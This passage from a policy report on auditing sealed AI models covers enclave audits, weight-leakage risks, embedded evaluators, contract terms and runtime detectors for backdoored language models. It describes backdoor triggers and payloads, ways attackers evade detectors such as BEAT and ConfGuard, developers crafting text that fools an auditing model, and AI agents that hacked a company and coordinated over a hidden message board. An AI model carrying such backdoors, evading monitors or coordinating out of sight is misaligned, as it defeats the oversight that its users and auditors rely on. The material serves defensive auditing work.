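|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
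| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as a GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.) Speed was the bigger obstacle, because generating a million answers of 100 tokens each would cost only $5,800 but take 1.7 years on one enclave machine.

Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to four bits per weight to fit it into the enclave, which probably explains part of its lower score. Their system can attest that a compressed copy came from a particular original, but this doesn't prove that the two behave alike. In principle, a backdoor could work in the original and fail in the copy, so an auditor looking for backdoors should insist on testing the file that the recipient runs.

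### Reading a large model's activations

GPU enclaves have removed most of these limits. The best evidence comes from Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued that outside evaluators need to see more than a model's answers, and examined how to give them that access securely. Pour Demain then designed a way to provide this access in enclaves and tested parts of the design.

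*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the design and the test. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves and so has an interest in a good result. The design lets an auditor record activations, steer the model by changing them, and compute gradients for the inputs. Many large models contain numerous sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time. The auditor can also see which experts handle each token. The system restricts and monitors what the auditor exports.

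*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a very similar architecture and three ways to host it, each dividing trust differently between the parties. According to its analysis, the enclaves are ready for production, but the audit tools on top of them still need to be built and tested.

For its test, Pour Demain used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from AISI that copies out a model's activations as it runs. On GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights spread over eight GPUs, the enclave slowed this work by 33.4%. On a second model, the slowdown was 38.3%. The timings for the second model show where the delay comes from:

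| How the model ran | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| One operation at a time, without the tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| One operation at a time, recording activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Producing one token takes hundreds of GPU operations. Normally the server records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. The tool has to run after each layer, which a replayed sequence doesn't allow, so the CPU has to send every operation separately. In an enclave, the traffic between CPU and GPU is encrypted, and each message adds a small delay.

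The 33% to 38% slowdown comes from the enclave alone. Running one operation at a time makes the model about 3.5 times slower even without an enclave, and the two effects together make it almost five times slower than in normal use. That is acceptable for an audit lasting a few days, but the recipient will need a spare machine or a weekend when the model is little used. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the layers under study one operation at a time, which should recover some of the speed.

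The size of leading models is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse an audit inside the enclave, at least for models that fit on one server. But these figures measure speed, not how often an auditor working this way would find a hidden behavior.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026, Google and its partners announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Blind Evals* that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The prompts concerned weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about content harmful in Singapore's context.

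Normally, either the evaluator has to take the risk of revealing its prompts by sending them through the developer's API, or the developer has to take the risk of handing over its weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares leaked prompts to exam questions a student has seen in advance.

In the pilot, the weights and the prompts were loaded into an enclave on a single H100 chip in Google's cloud. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that PySyft managed the submission and approval of code, and that Google could not see the prompts or the responses. AVERI decrypted and graded the responses to its own prompts and gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and nobody published a safety score.

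The evaluators saw only the model's outputs and recorded no activations or gradients, so the pilot was a well-protected black-box test. A recipient that runs a sealed model on its own premises can already keep its prompts from the developer by controlling the network. The pilot is more useful to a regulator without such premises, because it shows that a leading developer was willing to put a proprietary model into an enclave with an outsider's test. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing costs.

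None of the four trials let auditors inspect the internals of a model whose weights the developer kept secret, and none measured how well auditors detect planted behaviors. Researchers could measure detection without any developer's help by planting loyalties in several open models, sealing the models in an enclave, and asking auditors to find the loyalties through it.

### How results can give away the weights

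For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts in a Google-supported project for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They identify seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including theft of the model, stolen login details, and access that continues after the audit ends. An enclave that shuts down after each audit addresses continued access fairly well. Theft is harder to prevent because weights can leave the enclave in the audit results.

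Raw activations are especially risky. Much of a language model consists of matrices that multiply the numbers coming in, x, to produce the numbers going out, y:

y = Wx

Someone who knows enough pairs of x and y can solve for the weights W. If x has 8,192 numbers, then 8,192 sufficiently varied pairs are enough. Placed side by side as the columns of two square matrices X and Y, they give

W = YX⁻¹

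The activations from about 6,000 words of text could therefore reveal all 67 million weights of one such matrix, apart from rounding errors. An auditor who exported the inputs and outputs of every matrix could rebuild most of the model. Gradients can reveal weights similarly. Activations and gradients should both stay in the enclave, and only conclusions drawn from them should leave.

The most dependable control is a limit on the number of bytes leaving the enclave, because it works whatever the auditor's program does. One megabyte holds at most 500,000 weights of 16 bits each, less than a thousandth of one percent of a model with 70 billion weights. The limit has to cover all runs combined, because otherwise a dishonest auditor could take out more weights with each run.

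Small secrets can still leak. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive, and a few bytes are enough to record it. A hidden system prompt might take a few kilobytes. To protect such secrets, the developer has to read the audit program and restrict the content of the results as well as their length. Whole numbers within a fixed range are much safer than free text.

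### Who gets to read the audit code

A developer wants to read the audit program to make sure it doesn't leak the weights, but the auditor would rather keep it secret so that the developer can't train the next model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of outside evaluation protect the evaluator's secrets particularly badly. Using an enclave doesn't solve this on its own, because enclaves don't keep code confidential by default, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency.

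In most audits, the auditor can show the developer the code and hide the data. The developer of the tender model would learn that the audit office trains a probe and counts flags, but not which bids it uses. This is little help with the current model, because the developer has already committed to its hash, but it may help with the next one. The office should therefore change some of its tests for every new version.

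If the code has to stay secret too, the two sides can use the method that Trask and colleagues designed for the Gemini pilot. Each side shows most of its code and blacks out the sensitive parts. Software then confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, such as one that adds two arrays, and that none of these functions can send data out. The developer can also use this method to hide its model's architecture from the auditor.

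The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting Google's software to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work, so some of the code remained closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted.

Even when the method works, it only shows that hidden code can't send data out by itself. Hidden audit code could still use ordinary arithmetic to encode weights in its approved results, so the exit filter remains necessary. The developer's hidden code could also recognise prompts that look like tests and handle them differently. The auditor can avoid this second problem by insisting on an open-source server, so that only the weights stay secret.

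### What the signature depends on

According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees, as long as the chip's secret keys don't leak. But in the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system's image to check it. AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require.

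An audit on the ministry's server removes the developer from that position but gives the ministry physical access to the machine. The developer already accepted the risk of such access when it delivered the sealed model there. A regulator that doesn't trust the ministry should insist on using a neutral party's machine, because the ministry could forge an attestation with an attack like TEE.fail.

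Everyone depends on the chip, wherever the machine is located. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem with using enclaves for oversight. ANSSI notes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still regards it as a significant extra layer of defence. That assessment seems about right for a ministry checking a commercial supplier. Enclaves would reassure rival governments much less, because one of them might have influence over the chip maker.

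Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from several vendors, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a result harder to fake, but it also exposes the weights to more kinds of hardware. A flaw in any of them could leak the model, so a developer may reasonably refuse.

A certificate with a genuine signature can also be misleading. Comparing hashes reveals whether it was issued for a different file from the one in use. It is harder to notice that the right file passed only because someone had prepared it for the test. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed this with certificates based on cryptographic proofs. By carefully choosing the training data, they produced a model that was certified as over 99% accurate on the audit data but was less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind.

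The cryptography worked, but most such certificates cover only the model's behavior on a fixed set of questions. Luck and colleagues defined stricter security requirements and designed a protocol that provably meets them. An enclave would also have signed the misleading 99% score, so an auditor using one should write or draw fresh questions after the developer has committed to the file. A model that is right 30% of the time has practically no chance of scoring 99% on 1,000 fresh questions.

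### Sending a person

A human auditor can notice something odd and change the audit to investigate it, while an audit program runs only the checks its programmers thought of. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that on-site evaluations are common in nuclear power, but that most outside evaluators of leading AI models have not had access to developers' live internal systems. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as preferable but not currently feasible.

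This has since happened in at least one serious case. Investigators for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent six days on OpenAI's premises in 2026, after AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to MINT Research, they used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board the agents had used to communicate. Someone writing a program before the visit would hardly have thought to make it look for a message board. But the investigators could not examine how the behavior had arisen in training, because the agreed scope excluded that question.

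A visitor can't memorise 140 gigabytes of weights but can remember an unusual architecture or training method, and no exit filter can remove that knowledge. Developers have to rely on confidentiality agreements and on keeping phones and laptops out of the room. The visitor has to trust that the developer's screens show the right model.

An enclave can help with that last problem. The auditor could work at a terminal connected to an attested enclave that holds the recipient's exact weight file, with no way to copy anything from the screen. After a few days of exploring, the auditor could turn the most useful checks into a program that runs on every new version. The visit and the program together would probably find more than either alone, and the auditor wouldn't have to repeat the expensive visit for every update.

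### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove the result of a calculation without revealing the secret numbers used in it. ZkAudit, a protocol from 2024, uses such proofs to audit models. The developer publishes cryptographic commitments, which work much like hashes, to the training data and the weights, and proves that the weights came from training on those data. The developer can then answer an auditor's question and prove that the answer is correct. The demonstrations used image classifiers and simple recommendation systems.

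With such proofs, the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker or whoever owns the machine, but they are still far too slow for large language models. Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that proving which model produced an output slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. At a factor of 1,000, a one-hour test would take six weeks. An enclave that makes the same test five times slower is more practical for a large sealed model. Proofs are better suited to models with short calculations, such as a small credit-scoring model, when the parties don't trust the hardware. The proofs also need the correction proposed by Luck and colleagues, who exploited certificates of this type.

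### An open model as the auditor

A language model could also replace the human auditor inside the enclave. The developer and the auditor would first agree on an open-weight model, its instructions and the answers it may give. The auditing model could then query the sealed model, read its activations and follow up on odd results. Shutting down the enclave would erase all the data the auditing model had read, whereas a human auditor would remember some of it.

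Only early prototypes of this idea exist, so the AuditBench experiments are the best guide to how well it might work. In those experiments, white-box tools did not help the investigator on average, so a similar agent might not be much better at questioning the model from inside the enclave.

An auditing model could be more useful for reading records that the developer won't release. The ministry needs a suspect before it can find a secret loyalty. The model could read the secret fine-tuning data inside the enclave and report which suppliers do suspiciously well in the examples. If the filter allows only names from the ministry's own list of 40 suppliers, the answer reveals almost nothing else about the data. A dishonest developer could still remove the incriminating examples first, unless it had committed to the data when it trained the model.

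The developer could also try to fool the auditing model. Because that model is public, the developer can practise on a copy until it finds a text that reliably makes the model report that all is well. It can then hide the text in the training records or train the sealed model to produce it. The auditor can make this harder by choosing the auditing model at random from a long list after the developer has committed to its files. Taking a majority vote among several models from different companies would help too.

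False alarms need their own procedure, because the developer may be unable to defend itself in public without revealing the data it wants to protect. It could instead submit an explanation to the enclave, where the auditing model would reconsider its finding. For example, the developer might explain that a supplier does well in the examples because they all come from a market where it has no serious competitor. The enclave should log every appeal where the auditor can see it, since a developer that submits 30 slightly different explanations is probably searching for one that works.

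## Who can require an inside audit and on what terms

An audit inside the enclave needs the developer's cooperation, because the developer decides which programs may receive the model's key. A law or an existing contract can require the developer to cooperate, or the developer can agree when asked. As of December 2026, neither EU nor US law clearly gives the recipient of a sealed model a right to such an audit, so the recipient should get that right in its contract.

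### What the EU's AI Act allows

The European Commission has the strongest power to require an inside audit. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, if the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies with the Act. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of serious, large-scale harm. The Act presumes such risks in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*).

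The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the work. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, although developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their obligations.

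Article 92 doesn't mention weights, activations or enclaves, so its wording doesn't settle whether the Commission can require a developer to run an audit program in an enclave. The Commission could argue that such a program is an appropriate technical means of access. A developer could reply that weights aren't source code and that an API is enough. The Commission's reading seems more natural, because the article grants access to the model and not only to its answers.

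National market surveillance authorities have a separate power under Article 74 to access the documentation and the training and test data of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. They can get the source code only if they need it to check compliance and have exhausted the other methods or found them insufficient. This power is of little use for now, because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk requirements to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It may never help the ministry with the tender model, since comparing tenders isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

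The recipient has neither power. If it builds the model into its own system, it may count as a "downstream provider" and can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. The complaint must set out the facts, so a file of suspicious test results would help. The AI Office then decides whether to investigate.

EU law is more demanding in some other fields. Tlaie and Farrell point out that auditors of very large online platforms get access to source code and all relevant data, and that outside assessors of high-risk medical devices often review algorithms and training data. A hospital whose referral model counts as a medical device may therefore benefit from an outside review it didn't have to negotiate.

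### Voluntary access in the US

An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In May, President Trump had scrapped an order on voluntary reviews on the day he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China, according to CIO Dive. Earlier government testing was also voluntary, including the American and British testing described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

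A company that buys a sealed model has no right to see the government's test results, and the version tested before release may differ from the one delivered. A federal agency that wants to inspect its own copy would need a contract clause, as any other buyer would.

### How developers admit auditors now

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic compares the researchers to the examiners that regulators place in large banks.

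OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November 2026 and named four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower task. METR, for example, is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements. It draws on Сизов, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

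| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks |
| Scope | Models, safety practices and incidents | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
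| What the developer can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the auditor comment on redactions? | Yes, including whether they were justified | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions | Yes, if they affected the conclusions |

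OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that none of the four groups can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem able to talk to staff. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

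But broad access doesn't guarantee an informative report. In November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic's research speed after eleven weeks of work and about fifteen staff interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work began two months before Anthropic announced its terms, so the redaction rules in those terms may not have covered all of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four developers, states that the redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. A recipient should require a similar statement from its own auditor, because otherwise it can't tell whether the redactions matter.

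OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a public report, which attackers could use to exploit a fault. But a hospital already using the model needs to know at once, so its contract should set separate terms for notifying the hospital and for publishing the findings.

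None of these agreements covers a customer's sealed copy or requires the auditor to report to a customer. Goodfire's work comes closest to an inside audit because it analyses model internals, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. A customer offered a report from one of these audits as reassurance should ask for the hash of the model the auditors examined and compare it with the hash of its own file.

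The agreements do let auditors study what they can't learn from a sealed file. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise during development and weaknesses in the company's procedures. A recipient worried about a planted loyalty would ideally have an auditor who can examine both the developer's training records and the delivered file.

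### Appointing the escrow auditor

An auditor the developer chooses may be too friendly to it, while one the recipient chooses may alarm the developer. The two sides could agree on three or four firms when they sign the contract, and let the recipient choose among them when it wants an audit. The developer could then rule out competitors and insecure firms in advance, but couldn't reject each auditor in turn once a dispute had begun. Tlaie and Farrell propose that national authorities accredit evaluators, which would give the parties a list to choose from.

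Social ties, as well as money, can compromise an auditor's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. A contract can fix this more easily than it can fix the social ties, because few people have the skills for this work and many of them know each other. The auditor should at least disclose such ties and agree not to work for either side for a year or two after the audit.

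METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but took no payment from the company, and Transluce has a similar arrangement with OpenAI. Charity can't fund an audit of every sealed model. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Recipients of a model could also split the fee. If 20 hospitals run the same weight file, each would pay €10,000 for a €200,000 audit. Whoever pays, the fee should be fixed in advance and not depend on the result.

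The choice of law matters most when the parties are in different countries. Suppose a Finnish ministry buys a model from an American developer and they choose an auditor in Singapore. Each government might be able to demand the auditor's notes. The contract can't override laws that allow such demands, but it can require the notes to stay inside the enclave and the auditor to report any demand it may lawfully disclose. The contract should also name one governing law and a place for arbitration. Arbitration is useful because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which commits them to enforce foreign arbitration awards.

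The parties must also define what counts as a fault. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor asked to certify that a model is "safe" would therefore have to rely on personal judgment. The contract could instead specify a narrower question that is easier to answer, such as whether fine-tuning on one worked solution raises the model's score on hacking tasks much more than it raises the scores of honest open models.

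The recipient should receive the answer, the tests behind it, the auditor's confidence, a list of anything the auditor asked for and didn't get, and, where possible, a prompt that reproduces each fault. The recipient doesn't need the activations or the training examples.

### Why a developer might refuse

Developers worry most about theft of the weights, and auditors are attractive targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. It believes they accessed no sensitive information, but it counts both incidents as near misses.

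Trade secrets are another reason developers may resist an inside audit. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A human auditor may later work for a rival. And if one customer gets an audit, others will ask for their own.

The recipient can address the concern that an audit could expose the weights to theft by limiting the audit to an agreed program in the enclave, so that no weights are kept at the auditor's office. One audit can cover every customer whose file has the same hash, so fewer audits are needed.

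The secrecy argument is harder to answer when the audit covers training data or when a person visits to inspect. The recipient could normally accept an audit by a program, and ask for a visit only if the program or the recipient's own tests find something suspicious.

### After a bad result or a refusal

If refusing an audit costs a developer less than failing one, a developer that expects to fail will refuse. Let q be the developer's own estimate of the chance of failing, F the penalty for failing, C the cost of cooperating and R the penalty for refusing. The developer saves money by refusing whenever

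R < C + qF

Suppose failing the audit ends a contract worth €2 million to the developer, cooperating costs €50,000, and refusing costs €100,000. The developer gains by refusing if it thinks its chance of failing is above 2.5%. If refusing instead costs it the €2 million contract, that figure rises to 97.5%. The contract should therefore treat an unjustified refusal like a failed audit. An honest developer might still refuse because it fears theft, so a refusal doesn't prove that the model has a fault, but the recipient shouldn't have to accept the resulting uncertainty.

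The response to a bad result should be graded, because auditors make mistakes, as they did in the sandbagging game. The developer should have a short period, perhaps 14 days, to explain the finding or request a second test by another firm on the agreed list. Meanwhile, the recipient should be free to restrict or suspend the model without paying for the lost use. If the second test confirms a serious fault, the developer has to either refund the recipient or supply a corrected version, which needs its own audit.

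Even a favorable ruling may come too late, since arbitration can take a year and the enclave won't release the weights to an arbitrator. The developer should therefore approve a basic audit program at delivery and add it to the list on the key server, which in NVIDIA's design is on the recipient's premises. The recipient could then start an audit without further approval from the developer, provided the developer can't withdraw its approval unilaterally.

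### Clauses to put in the contract

A public body should put these terms in the tender documents, because EU procurement rules restrict substantial changes after the award. Bidders can then price them in, and the ministry can compare developers on how much inspection they accept. The contract should cover the following:

1. The recipient may order an inside audit once a year, after every new version of the weights, and whenever its own tests produce agreed signs of a fault.
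2. The right covers the exact file in use, identified by its hash, along with any adapter and system prompt.
3. The developer approves a basic audit program at delivery and reviews any new one within 20 working days. It may object only to a specific risk that secret information will leak.
4. The audit may read activations, compute gradients and fine-tune a temporary copy. The contract sets the maximum size and format of the results.
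5. The developer commits to hashes of its fine-tuning data and internal test results before delivery, so that the auditor can later check whether anyone has altered them.
6. The contract lists the acceptable auditors, their conflict-of-interest rules, the fee and who pays it.
7. The recipient and its regulator receive the findings when the developer does. Publication can wait up to 90 days while the developer fixes a fault.
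8. The developer can redact only categories listed in advance. The auditor states whether the redactions affected its conclusions, and a neutral person settles disputes about them.
9. The recipient may run its own tests without limits on queries, through the interface features agreed beforehand, and may show the results to a regulator.
10. The developer keeps the old version's key valid during an audit or dispute, unless continued use would be dangerous.
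11. An unjustified refusal has the same consequences as a failed audit, including the right to end the contract and recover the cost of switching to another model.
12. The audit rights survive a sale of the developer. If it goes bankrupt, a named escrow agent can still authorise the audit program.

A small hospital negotiating alone is unlikely to get all twelve clauses from a leading developer. It should give up the yearly audit before clauses 2, 3 and 11, because a right to inspect is of very little use if it covers the wrong file or if the developer can refuse with little consequence.

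## Checking live inputs and outputs when doubt remains

A hospital or ministry that has to keep using a sealed model after an inconclusive audit, or during a dispute about one, can check each request and answer live. Someone searching for a trigger before the model goes into service has to guess what it is, but once the model is in use, the attacker has to include the trigger in an input, and the recipient can record every input.

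Recording a trigger doesn't mean anybody will notice it. If the trigger is a date, every request after that date may contain it. A trigger can also be an ordinary topic. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained to insert an extra line of code into answers about Python, a common programming language. They did so in about 65% to 72% of those answers and in at most 1.5% of answers on similar topics. Questions about Python don't stand out, so the recipient would have to spot the extra line in the answers.

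For triggers that do stand out, researchers have built detectors that work without the weights.

### Testing whether an input switches off refusals

Many of the backdoors that researchers study make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, turn this into a test called BEAT:

1. The recipient collects about ten harmful requests, such as one for a program that hacks into a government database, and picks the one that the model refuses most consistently. This is the probe.
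2. It sends the probe ten times and stores the first ten tokens of each answer.
3. For each incoming text, it sends the probe followed by that text and again collects ten short answers.
4. A small language model converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector pairs the new answers with the stored ones so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible.
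5. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

Adding harmless text after the probe barely affects the model's refusals, but adding text that contains the trigger makes the model answer the probe instead of refusing.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on 14 backdoored models, including versions of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo. BEAT caught every triggered request when the threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms. It caught 99% to 100% of them, with 5% to 8% false alarms, when they set the threshold using only 100 harmless inputs, as a recipient would. Generating the ten short answers took 0.67 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B.

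An attacker who knows which probe is used can train the model to keep refusing it even when the trigger is present. BEAT did no better than guessing against this attack. The recipient of a sealed model can write its own probes, change them often and keep them secret from the developer. Another attack, which made triggered answers open with a refusal and then comply, also defeated BEAT until the researchers compared the first 50 tokens instead of the first ten.

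BEAT has nothing to measure if a backdoor doesn't affect refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle* retested it on six models whose trigger changed how they classified a text, and it caught 0% to 2% of triggered inputs at a 5% false alarm rate. It also failed on five small models whose backdoors switched off refusals, though some had never learned to refuse reliably. BEAT would probably miss the coding assistant that sabotages one contractor, because writing insecure code for an ordinary task involves no refusal.

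### Watching for recited text

A model that has learned a fixed payload generates it with unusually high confidence. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 10% of 10,000 training examples are poisoned. After three passes through the data, the model has been trained on the payload 3,000 times and on each ordinary answer three times. When it later produces the payload, almost every token has a probability close to 1. In ordinary text, token probabilities are often lower because several words could come next.

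ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99. If the count passes ten, it stops the answer and raises an alarm. It needs the probability of the most likely token at each step. It slowed answers by only 0.4%.

Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on two sets of multiple-choice questions and one of general conversation. The triggers were rare words, sentence structures and writing styles, and the payload was a command that downloads a malicious program. Average detection ranged from 94% to almost 100%, and average false alarms from 1% to 19%. Two other payloads, web links and hidden web page elements, were about as easy to detect, but false alarms for one of them reached 60% in the worst case.

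Models are also certain when they produce familiar or standard phrases. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DualSentinel*, found that ConfGuard wrongly flagged an average of 33% of ordinary instructions on Llama 2 models and 17.5% on Qwen2.5 models. When their own detector finds a suspicious run of certainty, it sends the request again with an instruction to rephrase the task instead of doing it. An ordinary model follows the new instruction, whereas a triggered one repeats the payload. This second check cut false alarms to 13% on Llama 2 and 5% on Qwen2.5, and the detector still caught about 96% of attacks. These false alarm rates are well above the "near-zero" claimed in the abstract.

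Both detectors depend on a fixed payload, so they would probably miss the sabotaged coding assistant for the same reason as BAIT.

### Checking a classifier's explanation

The hospital's model sorts letters into a few categories, which allows another check. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) ask such a model for a category and a one-sentence summary. Suppose a letter describes chest pain but contains a trigger that forces the answer "routine". The backdoor changes the category, but nobody has taught the model to justify that category, so the summary may have little to do with the letter.

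The detector measures the share of the summary's content words that also appear in the letter, and the similarity between the summary and the closest clause in the letter. It subtracts the higher of the two from 1 to get its score. The recipient sets a separate alarm threshold for each category using 256 ordinary letters. The check requires only one query per letter.

Liu and Zou tried four kinds of trigger on two 7-billion-parameter models and five tasks, including classifying film reviews, toxic comments and news articles. In 37 of the 40 combinations, at most 2% of triggered inputs were put in the attacker's chosen category without raising an alarm. The worst result was 50%, for one kind of trigger in news articles. The false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%.

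The results were much worse when the attacker also trained the model to write plausible summaries. On news articles, 69% to 92% of triggered inputs went undetected, even with a threshold that allowed 10% false alarms. A more thorough procedure requires exact quotations and checks whether the model chooses the same category from the quotations alone, from the text without them, and from separate parts of the text. It takes up to 12 queries and still missed 46% to 63% of triggered inputs. A developer who plants a backdoor can easily train the summaries too, so a recipient that distrusts the model's developer should expect results closer to these.

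| Detector | Interface needed | Triggered inputs caught | False alarms | Extra work per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAT | Text | 100% in the original tests; 0% to 2% when the trigger changed a category | 5%, set by the tester | Ten answers of ten tokens |
| ConfGuard | Probability of the likeliest token | 94% to almost 100% on average, for fixed payloads | 1% to 19% on average; 17.5% to 33% in a later test | 0.4% more time |
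| Explanation check | Category and summary | At least 98% in 37 of 40 tests; far fewer if the attacker trains the summaries | At most 3.7% | One query, which can also supply the category |

### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector that never misses a trigger produces mostly false alarms if triggers are rare. Suppose one request in a million contains a trigger and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others. A million requests then produce one real alarm and about 10,000 false ones. If p is the share of requests with a trigger, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

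pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

which comes to about 0.01% here. At 5% false alarms, the level in the BEAT tests, there would be about 50,000 false alarms for each real one.

A ministry that handles 5,000 requests a day would get 50 false alarms a day at the 1% rate, and one real alarm about every 200 days. Reviewers will probably stop reading the alarms carefully long before the real one arrives. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. By the 3/n rule, showing that a detector is this reliable takes three million clean inputs without an alarm. The studies above used at most a few thousand per test.

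Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms if their errors were independent. If each wrongly flagged 1% of requests, both would wrongly flag one in 10,000, leaving about 100 false alarms for each real one. It makes more sense to have both check for the same kind of payload, as in DualSentinel, than to combine BEAT and ConfGuard. Those two look for different kinds of backdoor, so requiring both to agree would miss most of what either can find.

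A much larger share of alarms are real when the trigger is common. If 2% of the ministry's requests concern the sabotaged contractor, and a detector flags all of them along with 1% of the other requests, about two thirds of the alarms are real. But these detectors may not react to a contractor's name, because it is an ordinary topic.

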